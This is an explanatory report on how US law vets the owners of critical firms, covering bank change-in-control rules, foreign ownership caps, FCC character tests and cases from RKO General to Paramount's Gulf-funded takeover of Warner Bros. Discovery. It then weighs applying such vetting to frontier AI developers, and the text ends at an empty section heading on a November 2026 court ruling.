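# Change-in-control approval and fit-and-proper tests for owners of critical firms, and their use for frontier AI developers

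## What it means to vet the owner of a firm

Owner vetting lets a public authority decide who may own or control a private company. In the United States, anyone who wants to take over a bank must first notify a federal banking agency, which can block the takeover. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, must give its approval before a television station can pass to a new controller. Similar rules cover nuclear reactors, casinos and companies with sensitive technology, and Britain, the European Union and China have their own versions.

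These laws use two main instruments. Change-in-control approval bars anyone from acquiring control of a firm until a regulator has agreed or a waiting period has passed. A fit-and-proper test assesses an owner's or manager's honesty, competence, record and finances. American bank law combines the two. A foreign ownership cap limits the share of a firm's votes or equity that foreigners may hold. It requires neither instrument, because officials can apply it by counting shares.

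No regime for vetting owners covers the companies that train the most capable AI models, at least when the buyer is American. Whether one should, and whether it would work, depends first on what it means to control a company.

### How a person comes to control a company

In the simplest company, each share carries one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Whoever casts more than half the votes can therefore choose the board and, through it, the management. Much less than half may be enough if the other shares are spread among many shareholders.

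Owning voting shares is only one way to control a company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, defines control in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024) as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is the interagency body that screens foreign investments. Its definition, in *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations), is the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. These matters include mergers, budgets, major contracts and the choice of senior managers. They also include moving or closing research facilities, the handling of secret technical information, and the hiring and firing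 of employees with access to critical technology.

The regulation comes with worked examples, and they show how little the size of a stake reveals by itself.

| Holder's stake | Other rights | Does the holder control the firm? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% of the voting shares | May terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% of the shares | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
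| 13% of the shares | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% of the shares | An irrevocable promise of passivity and two minority protections | No |
| 2% of a partnership, as general partner | Sole authority over all important matters | Yes, alone |

The "minority protections" are rights that keep a small investor from being cheated, such as a veto on selling the whole company or a right to buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage. CFIUS does not count the listed protections as control. The promise in the fourth row is a passivity commitment, in which the investor agrees not to influence the firm so that the regulator will not treat the investor as a controller.

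In the partnership example, two other partners hold 49% each and have no control. If they gain a veto over major investments and the right to choose the fund's representatives on the boards of the companies it owns, all three partners have control. So several people can control one firm at once, and a regulator that stops looking after finding one may miss the others.

### Separating votes from equity

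Equity is a claim on a company's profits and on what is left if its owners sell it. A company can issue different classes of shares so that an investor's portion of the votes differs from their portion of the equity.

If a founder owns 2 million of a company's 10 million shares and outside investors own the other 8 million, the founder has 20% of the equity. With one vote per share, the founder also has 20% of the votes, and the investors can appoint a new board whenever they agree to. If the founder's shares are instead super-voting shares with ten votes each, the founder has 20 million votes and the investors have 8 million. The founder then holds about 71% of the votes, and the investors cannot remove anyone even though they own 80% of the company.

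In general, a holder with a fraction *e* of the equity and *k* votes per share, where everyone else has one vote per share, commands this fraction of the votes:

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*)

That exceeds one half whenever *k* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. For a 20% holder the threshold is four, so even five votes per share would be enough (10 million votes out of 18 million, or 56%). With ten votes per share, the founder could sell down to just over 9.1% of the equity and still outvote all other shareholders combined, if each share sold reverts to one vote. Non-voting shares are the extreme case: if the investors' 8 million shares carry no vote, the founder decides every ordinary matter alone.

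Suppose one of the outside investors holds 2 million of the 8 million ordinary shares. This investor has 20% of the equity, the same as the founder, but 7% of the votes. CFIUS would probably not treat the investor as a controller if there are no special rights or side contracts. But if the company were a bank, the investor would be a controller in law, because the U.S. Code's provision on changes in bank control covers anyone who can vote 25% or more of *any class* of voting securities, and this investor holds a quarter of the ordinary shares. The definition of control differs between statutes, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has a still more detailed one for bank owners that dates from 2020.

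### Finding the person behind the shares

The name on a share register may belong to a trust, a broker or a shell company, so regulators ask for the beneficial owner, the person who enjoys or directs the rights of a share. The SEC's rule, *§ 240.13d-3 Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR, defines this as anyone who holds or shares the power to vote or sell a security, directly or indirectly, through any contract, understanding or relationship. Someone who can acquire either power within sixty days, for instance by exercising an option, generally counts as a beneficial owner too. A person who sets up a trust or proxy as part of a scheme to avoid reporting also counts.

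A bank that takes shares as security for a loan in the ordinary course of business does not become their beneficial owner until it has taken the formal steps to declare a default and has decided to vote or sell the shares. The exemption has further conditions. A lender can still eventually gain control through a loan, which is one reason bank regulators ask a buyer where the funds come from.

A group can also split a stake so that each member stays under the legal line. Rules on acting in concert address this. Under securities law, two or more persons form a "group" when they agree to act together in acquiring, holding, voting or disposing of a company's shares, according to Cleary Gottlieb (2026), a law firm advising institutional investors. The Federal Reserve's rule for bank buyers, in the eCFR's *§ 225.41 Transactions requiring prior notice*, goes further by covering knowing participation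 in "parallel action towards a common goal" of acquiring control, with or without an express agreement. It also presumes that close relatives, companies under common control, a trustee and the trust, and the parties to most voting agreements are acting in concert unless they prove otherwise.

Two CFIUS examples show how much agreements between shareholders can matter. In both, an American investor holds half the votes in a company and five unrelated foreign investors hold a tenth each. The five control the company if they financed their purchase together and vote as a block, but not if they have no commitments to one another. The share register is the same in both cases, so the regulator has to find out whether the investors have an understanding, which they may never have written down.

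### Four questions about any vetting law

Laws on owner vetting differ in what triggers a review, whom the regulator examines, by what standard, and what the regulator can do afterwards.

The most common trigger for review is a purchase. Anyone acquiring control of an insured American bank through a transfer of voting stock must first give the banking agency sixty days' notice. The Federal Reserve interprets "acquisition" to include a rise in a holder's percentage that results from the bank redeeming other people's shares. The communications title of the U.S. Code forbids the transfer of a station licence, or of control of a company that holds one, unless the FCC finds that the transfer serves the public interest. Because these licences expire, the FCC can also review an owner at renewal, even one who has bought nothing for years. CFIUS review applies only when the buyer is foreign.

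The triggers for a test deserve more attention than they usually get, because even a strict test doesn't apply to someone who never triggers it. The obvious example is an incumbent controller, someone who already controls a firm and is often its founder.

The bank statute requires the agency to investigate every person "by whom or for whom" the acquisition is to be made, which includes both the nominal buyer and anyone behind it. The agency may also refuse approval because of the managers the buyer proposes to install. Under a foreign ownership cap, by contrast, officials examine the shareholders as a group and only for their nationality.

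Some standards set numerical limits, while others leave the decision almost entirely to the regulator's judgment. US communications law bars a broadcasting licence for any company with more than one fifth of its stock in foreign hands. If foreigners hold more than a fourth of a parent company, the bar applies only if the FCC finds that refusal would serve the public interest. The FCC's test for transfers is "public interest, convenience, and necessity", which gives it wide discretion, although it may not reject a buyer because another would be better. CFIUS weighs risks to national security. The bank agencies' test is closest to an ordinary idea of fitness. They may refuse a buyer whose finances might endanger the bank, or whose "competence, experience, or integrity" indicates that their control would be against the interest of depositors or the public. They receive five years of the buyer's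 business history and balance sheets, along with details of any criminal indictments or convictions, the source of the money and any plans to sell or restructure the bank.

A bank agency that disapproves a purchase must give its reasons. The buyer can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal court of appeals, which overturns findings that are arbitrary or capricious. This review happens at the time of the purchase, so the agency needs other powers to act against an owner who passes and later proves unfit. Casino regulators have such a power because their form of the fit-and-proper test, the suitability finding, is a standard that the owner must keep meeting. CFIUS can let an investment proceed on binding conditions, known as a mitigation agreement. Disclosure laws are weaker. They let the state learn who the owners are and punish a failure to report it, but they don't let the state turn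 anyone away.

### Frontier AI developers and the two dangers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of producing their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and whose revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding year.

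Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust thresholds based on computing power alone. They cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. They would rather regulate the firm, perhaps any firm that spends more than a certain sum on AI research each year. The firm is also the natural unit for questions of ownership, since investors buy shares in companies.

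Their reasons for regulating the firm are also reasons to care who controls it. They expect frontier systems to be able to help people carry out large-scale cyber attacks and develop biological weapons, and they want oversight of a developer's internal procedures, such as how it protects algorithmic secrets and watches for sabotage by insiders. A controller appoints the people who run those procedures and can replace them, so the procedures are a safeguard only as long as the controller is willing to keep them. The controller also has a say in who gets the strongest models and on what terms.

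Capture means gaining effective command of a firm in order to use its power for private or hostile ends. It could be carried out by an individual, such as a founder with super-voting shares, an executive who outmanoeuvres the board, or a wealthy compatriot who buys in. It could also be carried out by a hostile buyer, most plausibly a foreign state acting through a fund or a friendly company. A hostile buyer has to make an acquisition, which a regulator can review, but an individual may have held the decisive votes since the company began, in which case there is no acquisition to review.

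### What an American buyer faces today

As of December 2026, an ordinary domestic purchase of a frontier AI developer does not require a finding that the buyer is fit to own it. The purchase would still go through merger review, which is easy to confuse with owner vetting because both require a buyer to give notice and wait. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, parties to large deals must report them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before closing. *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*, by the law firm Bracewell, gives the main size threshold as $133.9 million from 17 February 2026, far below any likely price for such a company.

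But the agencies then examine competition. The Clayton Act prohibits a merger whose effect may be substantially to lessen competition or to tend to create a monopoly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act* calls preserving competition an overarching purpose of the federal merger laws. A billionaire with a record of fraud but no other technology holdings would raise no obvious problem under that test, though a scrupulous rival developer might fail it. The bank statute lists the buyer's competence and integrity as a ground for refusal separate from monopoly and reduced competition, but for AI developers only the competition grounds exist.

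There are marginal exceptions, such as a developer that holds a radio station licence for another line of business and so would need the FCC's consent to a change of control. The state laws on frontier AI do not fill the gap. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, finds that the California, New York and Illinois statutes focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's act, in force from January 2027, will also require large developers to disclose their principal owners, but its disclosure section gives the state no power to reject an owner.

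Three more proposals are before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require a developer to get a licence before releasing such a model, but a sale of the developer would not trigger that requirement.

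## Foreign ownership caps in shipping, broadcasting and airlines since 1920

The simplest way to vet a company's owners is to check only their nationality. A section of the Merchant Marine Act of 1920, usually called the Jones Act after its Senate sponsor, reserved the carriage of goods between American ports for American ships. Congress wanted a merchant fleet the country could rely on in wartime, which meant keeping foreigners from owning it.

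A company counts as American for coastal shipping only if US citizens hold at least 75% of its stock, free of any trust in favour of a foreigner, and at least 75% of the votes. No contract or understanding may let a foreigner direct more than 25% of the votes, so a foreigner can't get around the cap by having an American hold shares on their behalf.

Radio raised the same worry about war. In 1919 the US Navy encouraged General Electric to buy out American Marconi, a British-controlled radio company, and the Radio Act of 1927 limited foreigners to 20% of a licence holder's stock. The Communications Act of 1934 kept that limit and added the 25% benchmark for parent companies. Congress also restricted foreign ownership of airlines, requiring 51% American voting ownership in 1926 and 75% in 1938. It also required American managers, and in 2003 it wrote into law officials' long-standing requirement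 that US citizens have "actual control" of the airline.

| Industry | Most that foreigners may hold | Other conditions | Can officials allow more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal shipping | 25% of the stock and of the votes | Chairman and chief executive must be citizens | Only by suspending the shipping laws for national defence |
| Broadcasting, direct stake in the licence holder | 20% of the stock or votes | None | No |
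| Broadcasting, stake in a parent company | 25% of the stock or votes | None | Yes, if the FCC does not find that refusal serves the public interest |
| Airlines | 25% of the votes | President and two thirds of the board must be citizens, and citizens must have actual control | No |

The statute lets the FCC approve foreign stakes above the limit in a licensee's parent company, but not direct stakes in the licensee. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *FCC Streamlines Foreign Ownership Rules and Codifies Existing Practices*, nevertheless describes the FCC as able to approve both. The FCC has relaxed the limit on direct stakes for telephone companies, using a separate power that does not extend to broadcasters.

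### Fox, 1994 and 1995

Rupert Murdoch, who was born in Australia, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy a group of US television stations. His company, News Corporation, which remained Australian, supplied more than 99% of the capital for the stations' parent company but held only 24% of the votes, just under the benchmark. Murdoch personally held the other 76%.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, challenged the arrangement, and the FCC investigated it in 1994. The law limits foreigners to a quarter of a parent's "capital stock" but doesn't explain how to measure it. Fox complied if the FCC counted shares, but its foreign ownership was nearly four times the benchmark if the FCC counted money invested.

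In May 1995 the FCC decided to count contributed capital when measuring foreign ownership, which meant that Fox had exceeded the benchmark for about ten years. It also found that Murdoch, an American, controlled the stations through his voting power. That July it let Fox keep its ownership structure, finding that this was consistent with the public interest.

So the FCC adopted a stricter method of counting foreign ownership and then waived the cap. The cap had also been no real obstacle to Murdoch at the start, because it depended only on his citizenship, which he changed. Becoming a citizen did not alter his business record or his plans for the stations.

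### Virgin America, 2006 and 2007

In December 2006 the Department of Transportation tentatively refused to certify Virgin America, a new California airline backed by British entrepreneur Richard Branson's Virgin Group. American investment funds held 75% of the airline's votes on paper, but the company had not shown that Americans really owned and controlled it. Virgin Group had helped to create the airline, financed much of it, licensed its brand to it and chosen its chief executive, Fred Reid.

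The airline offered to put Virgin Group's voting shares in a trust, reduce the group's board seats and remove its vetoes. The department accepted most of this in March 2007 but added conditions on financing and required the airline to replace Reid. Reid, a former president of Delta Air Lines, satisfied the nationality rule because he was an American citizen, but officials objected that Virgin Group had picked him. The airline received final approval in May and began flying in August.

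The test applied to Virgin America was much harder to evade than the one Fox faced, because officials looked at loans, contracts and appointments as well as shares. It was also slower and less predictable. The airline had applied in December 2005, and competitors such as Continental used the proceedings to argue against a new rival. The ban on foreign control of nuclear reactors requires a similar judgment, because the statute sets no percentage.

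### The FCC's rules since May 2026

A broadcaster whose parent wants to exceed the 25% benchmark for foreign ownership asks the FCC for a declaratory ruling, a formal finding that the ownership is acceptable. The FCC's *Review of Foreign Ownership Policies* (2026) sets out the latest rules for these petitions, which have been in force since 11 May 2026 and mostly codify the agency staff's existing practice.

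Petitioners must now measure foreign ownership at the "controlling U.S. parent", the first American company above the licence holder that controls it and holds no such licence itself. Some had been measuring it further up the chain, at the first company with a direct foreign shareholder.

The rules also cover "deemed" votes, which the FCC attributes to an investor for the purposes of a petition, whether or not the investor can cast them. *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the example of a foreigner who owns 10% of a holding company that has all the votes in a broadcaster. If the foreigner is "uninsulated", meaning no agreement keeps them out of the holding company's management, the FCC deems them to hold 100% of the votes. An insulated investor with the same stake would be deemed to hold 10%.

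The FCC treats a deemed vote of 50% or more as a measure of possible influence, not a finding of control, and uses it to decide which investors need individual approval. An investor with such a vote but no actual control can ask for advance permission to increase its stake to at most 49.99%, while an investor with actual control can ask to go to 100%.

Another change lets privately held companies that exceed the benchmark by accident file a petition to correct the problem without expecting a penalty, as public companies already could. A broadcaster might exceed the benchmark, for example, if a fund several levels up its ownership chain takes on foreign investors without the broadcaster's knowledge. Even a simple count of foreign ownership therefore depends on how well a company knows its own owners.

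On the same day in January, the FCC adopted a separate disclosure rule aimed at "foreign adversaries". According to Simpson Thacher's *The FCC Adopted Two New Orders That Update Foreign Investment Oversight Rules* (2026), these are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the deposed Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The FCC presumes that adversaries control a company if they hold at least 10% of its votes or equity, including non-voting shares. A company can rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence.

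Most broadcasters, mobile networks and owners of undersea cables must declare whether an adversary controls them. Companies with less sensitive licences, such as many business radio users, need to file only if the answer is yes, and amateur radio operators are exempt. Any company that answers yes must also list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The first declarations are due 60 days after the FCC announces the opening of its online filing system, or 120 days for small companies.

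The rule does not forbid any kind of ownership, but a false or late declaration can cost a company its licence in serious cases. The FCC called the rule "only the first step".

### Gulf money in Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery

In February 2026 Paramount's parent company agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN and HBO, for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. Three Gulf sovereign wealth funds helped pay for it. UC San Diego MacroLab's *Foreign Ownership & the FCC* lists their commitments as $10 billion from Saudi Arabia and $7 billion each from Abu Dhabi and Qatar.

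Paramount needed the FCC's permission because it owns 28 television stations. CNN is a cable channel without a broadcast licence, so the cap would not have applied to foreign investment in CNN alone.

The structure resembled Fox's. Only the parent company's Class A shares carry votes. The family of David Ellison, Paramount's chief executive, and the American investment firm RedBird own all of them, and the Gulf funds were to receive only non-voting Class B shares. The FCC's *Paramount Global Seeks Foreign Ownership Declaratory Ruling* (2026) lists the funds' expected stakes as 15.1% of the equity for the Saudi fund, 12.8% for Abu Dhabi's and 10.6% for Qatar's, or 38.5% together. Other foreign investors, including passive partners in RedBird's funds, brought the total foreign stake to 49.5%. Some reports wrongly give that figure for the Gulf funds alone.

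The FCC treated each fund as holding votes equal to its equity, although none could vote, so the funds had to go through the foreign ownership process. But because deemed votes are not control, Paramount said the investment would not transfer control to anyone, and it filed no transfer application.

On 17 September 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau approved the petition. Manfredi (2026), in *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment*, reported that the ruling allowed foreigners to own up to 100% of Paramount's equity in total. The named investors also received advance approval to hold up to 20% each. The three funds could therefore hold a combined 60% without seeking further individual approval.

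Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros* that David Brown, the official who approved the request, reasoned that more capital would strengthen broadcasting. He also accepted Paramount's assurance that the funds would have no influence over its stations. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Commission, replied that an investment that large buys influence over what a company says and makes. She had wanted the commissioners to vote on the request instead of leaving it to staff.

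One legal objection came from Senator Schiff's office (2026), which argued in a letter that the January rules capped advance approval at 49.99% for investors without actual control, so the FCC could not approve 100%. This seems to confuse the limit on a single investor with the limit on total foreign ownership. The 49.99% ceiling applies to what one investor may hold in future, and each Gulf fund had asked for 20%. Paramount's request for 100% covered all foreign investors together.

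The objection about influence is harder to dismiss. Liccardo (2026), a member of Congress, argued that Paramount's financial dependence would make it beholden to its largest shareholders whether or not they could vote. Paramount did not depend wholly on them for the purchase, because Larry Ellison, David's father, and his family trust had guaranteed the payment. But a company that hopes to raise more money from the same investors has a reason to avoid offending them. There is little evidence yet either way, because the takeover closed only on 6 October, when the combined company took the name Skydance.

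The FCC had approved foreign ownership above the benchmark before. In 2017 it let an Australian couple own all of a small group of radio stations, and according to Law360's *FCC Says OK To New Foreign Investors In IHeart Radio* it has let iHeartMedia take on additional foreign investors. The Paramount case stands out because the investors are governments and the company runs two of the country's main news organisations.

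The new disclosure rule would change little here, since none of the three Gulf states is on the adversary list. It could matter if Tencent, a Chinese technology company, invested. Gomez noted in a statement published by the FCC that Tencent had left the deal in 2025, when its involvement threatened to trigger a CFIUS review, and had since reportedly discussed rejoining.

### What a cap can and cannot prevent

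A cap works well against an open foreign takeover. No foreign government can buy most of the votes in an American airline, and officials can block a purchase without judging the buyer's intentions. Companies can also enforce much of a cap themselves. Listed shipping companies write the limit into their charters and deny votes or dividends to foreign-held shares above it.

Fixed limits also leave less room for favouritism, because an official who only counts shares has few favours to offer. But this advantage shrinks once officials can grant exceptions. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, called the Paramount takeover a "good deal" in March, the month before Paramount filed its petition. For broadcasters' parent companies, the 25% figure now mostly determines when they have to ask for permission.

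A cap on foreign ownership does not restrict domestic buyers. David Ellison now runs the company that owns both CBS and CNN, and the foreign ownership rules had no bearing on whether he should. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told reporters in March that the sooner Ellison took over CNN, the better (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). Some people would see a danger in an owner whom the government prefers, which a nationality test cannot address. The FCC has a separate character test for broadcasters.

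The same gap would matter for a frontier AI developer. A 25% limit on foreign votes would keep a foreign state from buying a majority of them, but it would not restrict an American founder with super-voting shares. If the limit applied only to votes, a foreign fund could also supply most of the company's capital, as News Corporation did for Fox. A foreign backer might need no shares at all if the developer relied on its loans or contracts. Once the Department of Transportation had found such ties at Virgin America, it could deal with them because its test included actual control.

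## The FCC's character test for broadcasters, from 1934 to the ABC licence dispute of 2026

American broadcasters must satisfy the FCC about their character as well as their nationality. Section 308(b) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the agency demand facts about the character, finances and technical ability of anyone who applies for a station licence or its renewal. Section 310(d), which requires the FCC's consent for transfers, makes the agency treat a buyer like a new applicant, including on questions of character. The consent requirement also applies to licence holders outside broadcasting, such as SpaceX.

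The usual justification is that the airwaves are scarce. In a May 2026 public notice, the FCC (2026) described a broadcaster as a trustee who gets free and exclusive use of a frequency and must serve the public in return. It treated character as one of several factors in the public interest. The character test concerns an owner's honesty and record of obeying the law, while the public interest also includes programming, local service and competition.

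Broadcast licences last up to eight years, so the character test can reach an incumbent controller each time a licence comes up for renewal.

### From petition to decision

After the FCC announces an application for a renewal or transfer, opponents can file a petition to deny it, backed by sworn statements of specific facts. Business rivals can file one, and so can viewers and listeners, who won that right in 1966 after the United Church of Christ challenged a segregationist television station in Mississippi.

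The FCC must grant the application if the petition raises no substantial question of fact and the FCC finds that the application serves the public interest. Otherwise, section 309(e) requires a hearing. The FCC issues a hearing designation order, which lists the questions in dispute, and an administrative law judge takes evidence and writes an initial decision. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

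The FCC generally cannot refuse an application without offering this hearing, in which the applicant usually bears the burden of proof. The FCC bears the burden if it wants to revoke a licence before it expires. An existing licence stays in force until the renewal case ends.

### RKO General, 1965 to 1991

RKO General, a subsidiary of the General Tire and Rubber Company, owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York, along with many radio stations. Its dispute with the FCC began in 1965, when it applied to renew a Los Angeles licence.

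At that time a rival could apply for a station's licence when it came up for renewal, and the FCC would compare the two applicants. Fidelity Television, a local group, applied for RKO's Los Angeles licence and alleged that General Tire gave business to suppliers on condition that they advertised on RKO's stations. Rivals also challenged RKO in Boston, and the FCC ordered a hearing on that case in December 1969. It later made RKO's Los Angeles and New York renewals depend on the outcome in Boston.

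An administrative law judge renewed the Boston licence in June 1974, despite finding that RKO had engaged in these reciprocal deals. By then the SEC was investigating American companies, including General Tire, for bribing foreign officials. In December 1975 one of the Boston rivals asked the FCC to reopen the case. RKO replied that the charges had no factual or legal foundation. In July 1977 General Tire released a report required by its settlement with the SEC, in which it admitted to bribery, a secret political fund and much else. RKO kept telling the FCC that the case needed no further evidence.

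The FCC did not act on the rival's request until June 1979. On 6 June 1980, it disqualified RKO from holding any of the three licences. It cited the reciprocal deals of the 1960s, General Tire's misconduct outside broadcasting, false financial reports and RKO's lack of candour during the Boston case.

Judge Abner Mikva, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), rejected most of this reasoning. The FCC had judged the reciprocal deals by a standard it adopted years later, and it had earlier excused much the same conduct in Los Angeles. It had held no hearing on what RKO's staff knew or intended before finding that RKO knowingly filed false accounts, although RKO's sworn statements denied any such intent. The FCC itself had conceded that General Tire's misconduct elsewhere was not disqualifying on its own.

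The remaining ground was lack of candour. RKO had withheld evidence about its parent company from the FCC during the case, and the court upheld the loss of the Boston licence on that ground alone. It sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC, because a finding about RKO's behaviour in one proceeding did not automatically apply to the others. Later judges took from the case a general rule, quoted in a 1995 FCC decision, that "truth and candor are always in issue". An applicant who lies at a hearing can lose on that basis even if the hearing order did not list honesty as an issue.

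One morning in May 1982, RKO's Boston station went off the air and a company formed by two of its rivals took over the channel. RKO kept its New York station with help from Congress, which ordered the FCC to renew the licence of any commercial VHF television station (channels 2 to 13) that moved to a state without one. RKO moved the station's licence to Secaucus, New Jersey, in 1983 and sold the station a few years later.

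In August 1987 another administrative law judge, Edward Kuhlmann, found RKO unfit to hold its remaining licences, which covered two television and twelve radio stations. He cited fraudulent billing, false financial statements and repeated lies to the FCC about a destroyed audit report, and called RKO's conduct the worst case of dishonesty in the agency's history. RKO appealed, but the FCC warned that it would almost certainly lose and advised it to sell the stations.

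The Los Angeles case ended in 1988 with a deal that the FCC supervised. Disney paid $324 million for the station and its licence. RKO received about two thirds of the money, and Fidelity, which had brought the challenge 23 years earlier, received the rest. RKO sold its last station in 1991.

The FCC drove RKO, a dishonest company, out of broadcasting, but it took a quarter of a century and RKO left with a good deal of money. RKO lost only its Boston station through a final decision against it. Everywhere else, it could keep broadcasting until it found a buyer.

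### Which misconduct counts

Before 1986 the FCC had no settled list of the misconduct that mattered, and its decisions were sometimes inconsistent, as the D.C. Circuit (2000) later noted. The FCC responded with its 1986 Character Policy Statement, which narrowed the inquiry to whether an owner was likely to be truthful with the FCC and obey its rules. Misconduct outside the FCC's field would generally count only after a court or another agency had ruled on it, and the FCC would usually disregard anything more than ten years old.

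A revision in 1990 kept this approach but widened the list again, mainly by adding felonies that had nothing to do with dishonesty.

| Conduct | Under the 1986 statement | After the 1990 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to the FCC or hiding facts from it | Counts | Counts |
| Breaking the Communications Act or the FCC's rules | Counts | Counts |
| Felony conviction involving dishonesty | Counts | Counts |
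| Any other felony conviction | Generally ignored | Counts |
| Court ruling against anticompetitive conduct | Counts if related to broadcasting | Counts if related to mass media |
| Unproven allegations of misconduct outside the FCC's field | Generally ignored | Generally ignored |

As an exception, the FCC may consider conduct before any conviction if it is so shocking that almost everyone would condemn it. The FCC also limited when a parent company's misconduct counts against a subsidiary. Much of the evidence about General Tire would have carried less weight under these rules, but RKO's concealment of it would still have counted.

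The FCC has used the character test against individuals who already controlled their stations. It refused to renew the licences of Don Burden's five radio stations in Nebraska, Indiana and Washington State after investigating favours he had done for political candidates. Four of the stations went off the air in September 1976. Michael Rice controlled companies with radio stations in Missouri and Indiana when a court convicted him in 1994 of sexually abusing children. The FCC revoked the companies' licences, citing the convictions and the companies' false statements about his continuing role. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit found that the agency had adequately justified its policies.

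The FCC could act without either man attempting a purchase. But in each case it had to prove something specific, and it acted only after the harm was done.

### Deals that ended at the hearing stage

Delay helped RKO, which already had its licences, but it hurts buyers because their contracts and loans have expiry dates. A hearing order can therefore end a purchase even if no judge finds the buyer unfit.

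Sinclair, one of the largest American owners of television stations, agreed to buy Tribune Media for $3.9 billion in 2017. It had to give up some stations to stay within the limits on how many one company may own. It proposed to sell WGN-TV in Chicago for $60 million to a company owned by Steven Fader, a car dealer with business ties to Sinclair's chairman. Sinclair would have kept running much of the station and had an option to buy it back.

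In July 2018 all four sitting commissioners voted for a hearing on whether Sinclair would be the real owner of WGN-TV and two stations in Texas, and whether it had misled the FCC about this. These were questions of character because they concerned Sinclair's candour. Tribune abandoned the deal three weeks later. Sinclair kept its existing stations, and in 2020 it paid $48 million to settle several FCC investigations, including one into its conduct during the Tribune deal.

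Standard General, an investment firm led by Soo Kim, agreed in 2022 to buy the broadcaster Tegna for $8.6 billion, including debt. In February 2023 the FCC's Media Bureau ordered a hearing on whether the purchase would raise the fees that cable companies pay for Tegna's stations and lead to job cuts in local newsrooms. The Bureau did not question Kim's honesty in its order. The financing expired on 22 May, before any hearing was held, and the deal ended that day.

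The question in the Sinclair order, who would really run the stations, was at least one a judge could answer from documents. Standard General faced questions about future prices and staffing, and could hardly prove its case on those before its financing ran out. Both deals collapsed without a decision that either company could have appealed in the ordinary way.

A broadcaster facing a hearing may also give up its licence before the FCC rules. In 2007, a woman died after a water-drinking contest run by a Sacramento radio station owned by Entercom. In 2016, the FCC ordered a hearing on whether to renew the station's licence, and Entercom gave it up the next year.

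### The order to renew ABC's licences early

On 28 April 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau ordered Disney to apply early to renew the licences of the eight television stations its ABC network owns. The order relied on a rule that lets the FCC require an early application if it considers this "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation".

The FCC's stated reason was an investigation into discrimination. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Carr (2026) wrote that he had asked for the investigation in March 2025 after reports that Disney considered race and sex in hiring, pay and promotion. The FCC's staff demanded documents that June and again in February 2026, and found Disney's answers deficient. Carr added that the FCC had reached no conclusion about the allegations. He also denied singling Disney out, noting that the FCC had ordered early renewal for another broadcaster, Bridge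 News, over repeated rule violations.

Critics called the investigation a pretext. President Trump had repeatedly attacked ABC's news coverage and its late-night host Jimmy Kimmel, and had said that networks should lose their licences. In March 2026 Carr had warned that broadcasters airing "hoaxes and news distortions" would lose their licences unless they changed course. Szóka and Cohn (2026) made the most detailed legal case in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny*, a filing for a technology policy group that supported ABC's renewal.

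They argued that the FCC was trying to avoid the safeguards that apply to revocation. None of the eight licences expires before 2028, and the one for ABC's New York station runs until June 2031. If the FCC could call in a licence years early and then refuse to renew it, it could in effect revoke the licence without having to prove its case.

According to Szóka and Cohn, before that April the FCC had last ordered an early renewal in the Leflore case of 1972. It asked for that application seven months before the licence expired, only three months earlier than broadcasters must apply today. Szóka and Cohn gave the order against Bridge News little weight as a precedent because it came one day before the order against ABC.

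The dispute was about renewal in the public interest rather than Disney's character. The FCC had not found that Disney lied to it, and no court had convicted the company of a felony. In its notice of 29 May, the bureau named only the employment rules as a specific ground for refusing renewal. But it also said that early renewal would let the FCC examine whether the stations had served the public interest, which opened the proceeding to complaints about programming.

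Several conservative groups filed petitions against the renewals. The Center for American Rights accused ABC of partisan bias and alleged other violations of federal law. Szóka and Cohn replied that those alleged violations did not meet the standard of the 1986 character statement.

### The court ruling of November 2026

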